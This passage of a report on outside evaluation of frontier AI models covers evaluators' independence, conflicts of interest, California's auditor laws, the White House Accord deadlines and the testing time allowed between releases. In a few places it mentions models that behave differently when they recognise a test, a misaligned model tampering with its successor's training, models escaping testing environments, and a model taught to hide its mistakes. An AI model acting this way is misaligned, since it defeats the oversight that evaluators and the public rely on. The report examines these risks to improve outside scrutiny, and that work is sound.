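| Who sets the scope | METR assesses risks across the company; the details of Accenture's work are unsettled | Each project has an agreed subject; METR sets priorities within one training run; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
| Who may publish | METR, without a veto on its conclusions | Apollo and Transluce write their own public reports; Goodfire publishes some findings |
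| What the company may redact | Non-public information; METR can disclose that this happened | Confidential information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |

The rule on internal-only models may matter most. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it finds serious deception in that model, it can't tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. The committee is outside management and could act on the findings, but it is still part of OpenAI.

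### Why evaluators want to be inside

Evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch some of the most serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, because the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.

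Apollo adds that the danger often depends on the company as well as the model. An outsider who sends questions to a finished model can't learn whether the company's monitors cover every copy in use, or how staff respond to a warning. Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. Training records and internal use can show how a model behaved when it may not have thought it was being tested.

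Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who works on ethics, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards have warned about the opposite danger, "cultural capture". Inspectors who work among a company's staff can come to share its view of which risks are normal and which objections are unreasonable, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. Six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment are exposed to this danger.

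Apollo's argument is convincing about what an evaluator needs to see, but it doesn't resolve the concern about capture. Evaluators could get some of the same access through shorter visits or by studying records elsewhere. However, METR's investigators at OpenAI misunderstood the name "PHASEONE" until their third visit, and a team that leaves after six weeks will probably make more such mistakes than one that stays a year. Companies could keep the same evaluation organisation and rotate its staff, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

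Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests also partly protect against capture, because a second team can check whether the first was too generous. Much of the work done by embedded evaluators will be hard to repeat because outsiders cannot see the records.

### Fees from the company under test

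Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from governments or a shared fund. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic went ahead because neither source of funding exists yet.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Apollo charges market rates but accepts no payment that depends on results, and no other grants from companies it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious rewards for leniency, but a satisfied client is still more likely to offer another contract.

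METR accepts no money from AI companies, and Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot. They need donors instead, and a donor may own part of the company being tested. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but that doesn't rule out a gift from an outside investor with a large stake in one.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce plans to use the standard when it reports the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Publishing each major donor's holdings would let readers judge the problem themselves, though some donors might refuse and give their money elsewhere.

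### Dependence on goodwill

Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the company's permission to enter. Gyges argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. This is a major difference from bank supervision, because a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report.

OpenAI has more control over Transluce. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, as does every request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so an unreasonable refusal would at least embarrass OpenAI. But the two intend to arrange a larger assessment in early 2027, soon after the pilot ends, so Transluce will probably be negotiating for that access while it writes its report. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 has no way to stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

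Free credits also tie METR to developers, who could withdraw them after a critical report. This dependence hasn't stopped evaluators from complaining. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI's terms during its own pilot, and METR disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. These are good signs, but complaining about access is easier than telling the public that a company's most valuable product is unsafe. Such complaints can even protect an evaluator's reputation if its findings later prove incomplete.

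### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

METR recruits from the companies it assesses. Joe Benton recently left Anthropic to join it, and another staff member, Rif A. Saurous, was previously a researcher at Google. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to testing models. Former employees know what records a company keeps and which questions its staff would rather avoid.

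An evaluator who used to work at the company may own shares in it, defend decisions they helped to make, or go easy on former colleagues. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That would remove the financial conflict, but loyalty to former colleagues or past decisions is harder to detect.

Bak-Coleman worries more about moves in the other direction. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation. During an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company for four times his salary, plus equity. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses such offers, as well as recent employment and past consulting. Although the example is exaggerated, the temptation is real. Anthropic advertises pay of up to $850,000 a year on its frontier red team, and six people who have just spent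 months learning how the company works would be attractive recruits.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with the evaluator METR. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sided with whistleblowers and argued that the dismissals exposed the danger of self-policing. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in deciding who can receive its secrets, and an employee with good motives can still break a confidentiality agreement. But even a justified dismissal may make other employees more cautious about answering an evaluator's questions.

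An evaluator at OpenAI can't freely publish what employees reveal. Apollo may use information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistakes and rumours, but it also means an employee's warning about something that left no written record may never reach the public.

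### Personal ties and shared beliefs

Curi reported in September that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended.

That answer is reasonable for the investigation but not for later work. METR agreed to new assessments at OpenAI in November, when Christiano was already on the board. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. In this case, it could keep the investigator off OpenAI work. Disclosure alone would let readers allow for the conflict, but they could not tell whether it had affected the findings.

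METR has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In the passage that Gyges quotes, it also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing the company.

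Accounting has a much larger workforce, though, so if one firm has to withdraw from an audit, another can usually take over. METR would be much harder to replace, particularly for work that requires experience with frontier training. Strict rules would make its reports more trustworthy but might prevent it from producing some of them.

Some White House officials also distrust evaluators because of their links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator with that belief might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at Anthropic might understate it. Critics accuse the same evaluators of both biases, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out. It is better to judge evaluators by whether they publish enough of their methods for people who don't share their views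 to check the results, though redactions make this difficult.

### Other business with the same customers

Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond its evaluation contract. It helps companies and governments adopt AI, and according to Stanciuc, it uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than any other Anthropic customer does. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage a product Accenture uses and recommends to others. Since 2002, American law has limited the consulting services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit, partly to prevent this kind of conflict.

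Anthropic says a good evaluator is independent, meaning that it does not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to lose Anthropic's fees without much harm, but it would have more trouble replacing a tool its staff use every day, so operational dependence is the greater concern. Anthropic says it chose Accenture for its wide experience of how businesses use AI.

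OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but another offer that large may come. Goodfire is also using its own platform for the OpenAI project, so a successful assessment would help advertise its product.

Nonprofit and research-focused evaluators also develop products. Apollo promotes a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. SecureBio licenses its biology tests to developers. Product income could reduce an evaluator's need for assessment fees, but only if many of the customers aren't the companies it assesses. An evaluator that sells a monitoring tool might also be too quick to conclude that a developer needs more monitoring.

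### Whether companies act on outside findings

An independent report achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, provides the most systematic evidence on whether companies ignore such reports. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

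Casper and his colleagues counted 211 of these findings, fewer than half, as adverse, meaning they concerned a particular model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public record that the developer had taken a specific and proportionate step, such as changing the model or restricting access, and had credited the finding.

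The researchers found no such record for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They found some sign of influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure does not measure how many warnings companies ignored, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention or admitting that an outsider found it. It may also fix several flaws at once without saying who reported each. The study also covers only published reports, while much of the work that developers commission stays private. For example, OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o reported directly to staff who could add safeguards.

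Even so, this seriously weakens evaluation as a form of public oversight. If outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem or did nothing, the company gets little credit for acting and little blame for not acting. Embedded evaluators could help by going back to the records to check whether the company made a change, but only if their agreements cover that follow-up work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks may end before OpenAI has finished responding to their findings.

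### Ways to reduce the conflicts

Pooled funding would break the direct financial link between an evaluator and the company it tests. Each developer would pay into a fund, and someone else would decide how to spend the money. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 0.1% of its revenue would raise about $68 million a year, nearly as much as METR's donors committed in six months.

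Who controls the fund would matter as much as its size. SecureBio already receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, so it doesn't depend on a single company for that money. But evaluators would still depend on the industry if developers controlled the fund. Developers could also stop voluntary contributions after a damaging report. A compulsory levy would require a law, and neither kind of funding would guarantee evaluators access to a model.

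A regulator could go further and assign evaluators to companies, so that developers could not choose a friendly evaluator or drop a harsh one. This would make embedded evaluation much more like the bank supervision that Amodei described. The regulator's own independence would also matter more, and the recent pressures on the American testing centre suggest that governments have conflicts of interest too.

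The shortage of evaluators limits this remedy. If only two or three organisations can do a particular assessment, and one has recently worked for the developer, the regulator has only one or two others to choose from. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Competitors would have the skills and the motive to find faults, but Curi reports that some people think such fierce competition makes the idea unlikely to work. Each developer would also be giving its secrets to the companies that could profit most from them.

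Cooling-off periods would address job changes. An evaluator could bar new staff from assessing a former employer for a year or two, and a developer could agree not to hire anyone who had recently assessed it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules also need to cover job offers, which can influence someone before they accept.

METR could probably afford a cooling-off period. Paying each of its six people at Anthropic $320,000 not to work for a developer for a year after leaving would cost $1.92 million, less than 3% of the $71 million its donors recently committed. Losing their skills for that year would be a bigger problem, and some candidates might turn down an evaluation job that closed off better-paid work. Evaluators would more easily accept a ban on joining only the companies they had assessed, although METR now assesses most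 of the leading ones.

A guaranteed right to publish would need to cover evidence and timing as well as conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out in September include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but harder to justify for a finding that managers broke a safety commitment, which would give attackers nothing useful. A fixed deadline would give a company time to repair a flaw without letting it delay bad news indefinitely.

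Some evidence will have to stay secret whatever the rules. Apollo Research has already secured a term that bars OpenAI from requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of the public version can't check whether each redaction meets that standard, but an outside body with access to the full report could. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove. Even a heavily redacted report could then give the result for each claim.

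The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for handling evaluators' findings, drawing on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A company would have to respond to each serious finding, and someone would check the fix. This duty could also cover findings that are never made public, including those about internal-only models, as long as the body receiving them could force the company to act.

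## Auditor requirements in California and the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Governments are starting to set rules for this work. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and in December six large companies promised the White House that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Neither the laws nor the promises legally require a developer to undergo an audit, but both increase demand for people who can conduct one.

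### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors who have shown that they can assess the risks of AI. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for this status. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether the companies they assess control them. Verifiers may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

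The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier for problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. It would have to judge lapses like the theft of METR's API key in March 2026.

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does give companies one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

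Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor checking whether a developer had done so would probably have to register, but a virologist hired to probe a model for the developer's own purposes probably would not. An earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the signed laws omit those assessments.

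The signed version of CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets independence rules for auditors. They can accept a reasonable fee, but can't have any other tie to the company that would be likely to impair their judgement. They can't audit anything they helped to design or run. Someone who leaves a developer must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had material responsibility there. Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

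An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after they finished auditing it. Without that rule, they can accept an offer from the company as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must give the company a signed report that includes the results, possible remedies and any important gaps in the evidence or access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish this report.

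### Plans to make audits compulsory

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It moved up the deadline for SB 813's requirements by eight months and the opening of the register by 13 months. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. Newsom also told the agency to consult national experts on stronger rules, such as making large frontier developers host verifiers on site and have them check the safety reports that state law already requires.

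The agency's report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who previously advised the American government's AI testing centre. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal, which would let the state shut down a dangerous system if the company refused to contain it.

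Testing at every stage would take much more labour than a check before release, which can already last several weeks. An auditor who followed a model from early training into public use could spend many months on it.

On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that an executive order the following week would help agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). McNerney has proposed compulsory safety evaluations. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to put "independent verification" into law. Newsom thinks the bills could pass within a few months, so California might make verification compulsory before it has approved any verifiers.

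### The Accord's deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026. The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. The table combines these dates with California's.

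| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six Accord companies | Hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | The six Accord companies | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |
| 1 May 2027 | California's Government Operations Agency | Publish the requirements for verifiers |
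| 1 December 2027 | California's Government Operations Agency | Open the register of auditors |
| 1 January 2029 | Anyone selling covered AI audits in California | Be on the register |

The White House's list of deadlines doesn't specify what qualifications the external auditor needs, what it must examine or whether it may publish its findings. Stan points out that the auditor also has no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost any outside firm.

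Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before its control standards are due, so it may not yet know which expertise the audit will require. Hiring early could still help if the auditor warned the company that a proposed standard was too vague to check. But in California, an auditor who helped design the controls could not later audit them for compliance with state law.

The standards are also internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor could then determine whether Meta had followed its own rules, but not whether Meta was safer than Google. The six companies do different work. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so its auditor may need different skills from OpenAI's.

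### Who could fill the posts

Anthropic and OpenAI could name evaluators they already work with: Accenture and METR for Anthropic, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for OpenAI. The listed deadlines don't rule this out, although a six-week review of OpenAI's deception tests would be a very narrow audit. No company appears to have publicly announced an auditor hired specifically to meet the Accord deadline.

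Nonprofit evaluators know the most about dangerous behaviour in frontier models, but they are small and already busy. METR has six people at Anthropic and further work at OpenAI, so it would struggle to take on four more companies. Security firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan have more experience breaking safeguards. They could test whether a company's controls withstand an attack, but an audit may also have to cover staff training and responses to warnings.

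Large consultancies have enough staff to work for several developers at once, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is the clearest sign of one entering this market. Specialist audit firms have also shown interest. BABL AI, which already audits AI systems, supported AB 1405 in April 2025 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). BABL AI published that article itself, and supporting a register doesn't show that the firm could test a frontier model.

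Under AB 1405, licensed accountants automatically satisfy the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. These terms make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, but they are not evidence that many have done so.

Accountants are well suited to checking that a developer ran every biological test it had promised before releasing a model, and that nobody altered the results afterwards. They could not judge whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary expertise, but accountants can meet this requirement through their profession's general rules on competence. The accountancy board might then have to decide whether a team knew enough about virology or reinforcement learning.

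An accounting firm could hire specialists or subcontract the technical work to an organisation such as SecureBio. This would use the accountants' skills and spare the specialists some administration. But it would not increase the number of virologists available, and the client would have to pay for another layer of management.

### A specialist for every role

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who warned about cultural capture, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team must match the development team role for role. He argues that a team can't audit work that none of its members understand how to do.

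Suppose one person at a developer chooses the training data, another designs the rewards and a third builds the monitors. An auditor who understands only monitoring could confirm that the monitors work. But if the reward designer had accidentally taught the model to hide its mistakes, the auditor might not know which training records to request or whether the designer's explanation made sense.

Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. METR's investigation at OpenAI only partly supports him, because AI models made a huge collection of records useful too. Answering auditors' questions also takes the developer's most knowledgeable employees away from their own work.

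Taken literally, the role-for-role rule is probably too strict. Financial auditors can find fraud at an airline without being able to fly a plane, and one experienced researcher can cover several jobs. The rule is more convincing for technical judgements that a written procedure can't fully describe. It also applies to roles rather than individual employees, so a developer with 500 software engineers would need at least one auditor who understood their work.

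Even this limited version would make audits expensive, because the auditor would have to hire from the same professions as the developer. If each audit needed ten specialists at $320,000 a year, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised ranges for red-teamers, the salaries would come to $3.2 million per developer. The total for all six Accord companies would be $19.2 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in about two and a half hours.

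The 60 specialists, more than twice the technical staff METR lists, would be harder to find than the money. The rarest roles might also cost far more than $320,000. If the audit organisations tried to match developers' best offers, developers could raise pay in response, and wages would rise without many more experts becoming available in the short term.

Auditors may not have to match developers' pay fully, since UK AISI attracts good researchers for much less. But UK AISI offers them variety and freedom to publish, which they wouldn't get at a private audit organisation whose staff spend a year checking one company's controls and whose reports stay confidential.

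California's independence rules make hiring even harder. The person best qualified to audit a training method may be someone who recently worked on it, but AB 1405 makes that person wait a year before auditing their former employer. They could audit a competitor immediately, but the competitor might hesitate to reveal its methods to someone who had just left a rival, even with a confidentiality agreement.

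### The benefits and risks of accreditation

Accreditation means that a trusted body checks an auditor's competence before clients rely on its work. This matters because a poor audit can look much like a good one. A frontier developer may be able to spot the difference, but a court, an insurer or a member of the public usually can't. A developer that mainly wants a certificate also has less reason to care about the audit's quality.

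The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The paper argues that safety claims still rest on tests run by developers or by vendors they have selected. Combining the two functions would stop a developer from choosing a cheap and lenient evaluator. It would also give one organisation a great deal of power, since an evaluator that lost its accreditation could also lose its income.

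California's register will do little to screen auditors for skill. Auditors must describe their methods and the basis for any claims about accuracy, but they don't have to pass an examination. Verifier status under SB 813 is a more serious test of competence. To administer that test well, the Government Operations Agency will need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and other employers will want them too.

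Even light regulation can keep small organisations out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might have to employ one fewer researcher. The state could avoid this by subsidising the register.

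Depending on how the agency interprets them, the independence criteria in SB 813 could also exclude good evaluators. The agency must consider whether a verifier depends operationally on the company it assesses. METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment, and OpenAI supplied the computing power for METR's investigation there. Interpreting this criterion strictly might exclude METR, but interpreting it loosely might make it meaningless.

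As long as verification is voluntary, a developer can hire an evaluator that isn't officially approved. If California makes verification compulsory, a shortage of approved verifiers could delay releases or push the agency to approve weaker applicants. Temporary approval for evaluators with a good record would help, provided the agency reviewed their first audits closely.

The other danger is that competent auditors will follow the rules and still certify a weak test. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, explains that designing evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to is still very difficult. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but Krywko reports that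 no standard for a rigorous AI audit has been agreed.

Research by Transluce shows how hard it may be to write one. Its staff gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models tended to respond more cautiously to people who seemed to work at an AI company. An auditor working through an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when there is no sign that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that this wouldn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

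CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. SB 813 carries a similar risk, because a company could defend itself in court with a favourable but superficial audit. The law limits this risk by letting the court give the audit little weight.

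Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared California's rules would conflict with national and international standards still in development. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept similar audits where practicable. OpenAI supported both laws and also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

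In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) cites a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. A shared body would use scarce testers efficiently, but its approval would mean little unless the developers gave up control over it.

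### Starting before the standards are ready

Newsom and Becerra want to move quickly because the risks are already serious. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A settled standard could take years, and by then the models would have changed again. Auditors also learn by doing, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

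CDT thinks outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and find risks that a company's own staff would miss, but its warnings are a reason to be careful with claims about what an early audit proves. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors cover every copy of a model and whether managers acted on warnings. These checks don't require a perfect test of the model itself, but an official statement that the model is safe would, and a weak test could give the public false confidence.

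Any early audit should therefore state what the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 already requires this, but only in the report to the company. Lawmakers could make that part of the report public, except for details that would help an attacker.

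## Model releases in 2025 and 2026 and the time left for testing

Most red-teaming has to fit between the day a model is ready to test and the day the company releases it, whereas an auditor with a year-long contract can work through a company's controls at a steady pace. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models so often that a month-long test would usually have still been under way at the next release.

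### How often new models come out

OpenAI and Anthropic each released new language models on at least nine dates in the twelve months to 5 December 2026. The table shows the gaps between releases in two periods of that year. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and from two websites that track releases, systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. Models released on the same day count once, and image and voice models are left out.

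| Developer | Release dates in 2026 | Days between releases | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 and 17 February, 7 and 16 April, 28 May, 9 and 30 June, 24 July | 12, 49, 9, 42, 12, 21, 24 | 21 days |
| OpenAI | 29 September, 26 October, 5 and 17 November | 27, 10, 12 | 12 days |

OpenAI's row covers only seven busy weeks, so its median for the whole year was probably longer.

Many of these models were less capable than one the company already had. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation in April, scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. The later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 64.3% and 69.2%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released 63 days after Mythos Preview, were Anthropic's first models to beat its score. Someone who tested only the models that set new records would therefore have had about two months between releases instead of three weeks, but would have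 skipped Opus 4.7, which far more people could use and whose safeguards therefore mattered more.

### How long testers get

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious rather than less.

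The report relied on eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Testers in 2025 could rerun many tests that GPT-4's testers had to invent, which supports his claim, but rerunning a test only finds dangers that somebody already knows to look for. If a new model had a danger as hard to find as GPT-4's, a tester given one week would need about seven more to find it.

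A few days later, METR published its results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that it had tested the models in a "relatively short time" and with only simple software for running them as agents. METR expected that more effort would improve the models' performance, so its scores were closer to a minimum than to a measure of what the models could do. It also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

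The complaints continued in July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limited the number of requests on it. They soon reached the limit and couldn't finish large tests before the release. The article includes no reply from a developer.

| What the testers examined | Time | Source of the figure |
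|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before its 2023 release | Six months | City AM, citing the Financial Times |
| OpenAI's models, spring 2025 | Days | Semafor, citing the Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week each for outside evaluators | *Expanding External Access* |
| Some frontier models, summer 2026 | Days instead of weeks | Axios |
| OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, 2026 | Three weeks | METR |

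The six months for GPT-4 probably include work by OpenAI's own staff, while the week for each Claude model applies only to outsiders, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The evidence for 2026 is thin and consists mainly of anonymous complaints to one news outlet. In all of these accounts, though, outsiders now often get a week or less.

The longest test in the table that concerns current systems lasted three weeks. It was not a test of one particular model, and it could take that long because no release date depended on it.

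### How many people the work would take

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many testers OpenAI and Anthropic would need:

testers needed = (releases a year × risk areas × expert hours per area) ÷ hours one tester can supply a year

The following inputs are assumptions, though most have some basis in the evidence:

- **Releases:** 20 a year, or ten for each company. Each had at least nine.
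- **Risk areas:** four. When OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5, it named long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking among the subjects.
- **Expert hours:** 150 for each area, the total Anthropic reported for its biology project in 2023.
- **Hours per tester:** 10 a year for a part-time specialist, like some members of OpenAI's old network, and 1,500 for a full-time employee, after holidays, training and meetings.

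The work comes to 12,000 hours a year, which would take 1,200 part-time specialists or eight full-time employees. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Specialists at 10 hours a year | Employees at 1,500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 8 |
| 12 releases, one every two months from each company | 720 | 5 |
| 30 releases, roughly Anthropic's pace from February to July at both companies | 1,800 | 12 |
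| 8 risk areas | 2,400 | 16 |
| 40 hours per area, one expert for a week | 320 | 2 |
| 600 hours per area, three experts for five weeks | 4,800 | 32 |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the answer, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. That is the number of hours a tester can supply, which differs 150-fold between the specialist and the employee. If the company uses only employees, the hours spent on each area matter most. The number of releases changes the result much less.

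Eight employees would be a small team, costing $2.56 million a year at $320,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's pay range for red-teamers. But the formula assumes that every hour is equally useful, and the same eight people would have to cover biology, hacking, deception and autonomous work. It also leaves out the staff who build tests, run the software and write the reports. Testing 30 releases for 600 hours in each of eight risk areas would take 96 employees. That is a large share of the few hundred people who work on frontier safety at nonprofits and government institutes, and it would cover only two developers.

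The figure of 1,200 part-time specialists is also misleading, because a virologist working ten hours a year would need more than a decade to spend as much time with a model as Anthropic thought necessary. The model would be out of use well before then.

### Why more people can't replace more time

The formula also spreads the work evenly over the year, but the work arrives in bursts. In a five-day testing window, one person can supply about 40 hours. To put 150 hours into each of four areas, a company would need 16 people at once, twice the average over the year. If OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the same week, they would need 32 between them. Most of those people would then wait for the next release, unless they had other work they could drop at short notice.

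Some testing can't be sped up by adding people. A tester trying to break a model's safeguards often needs one day's failures to decide what to try the next. Experience with an earlier version helps only if the new model behaves similarly. Laboratory trials that last for weeks don't fit into a short testing window.

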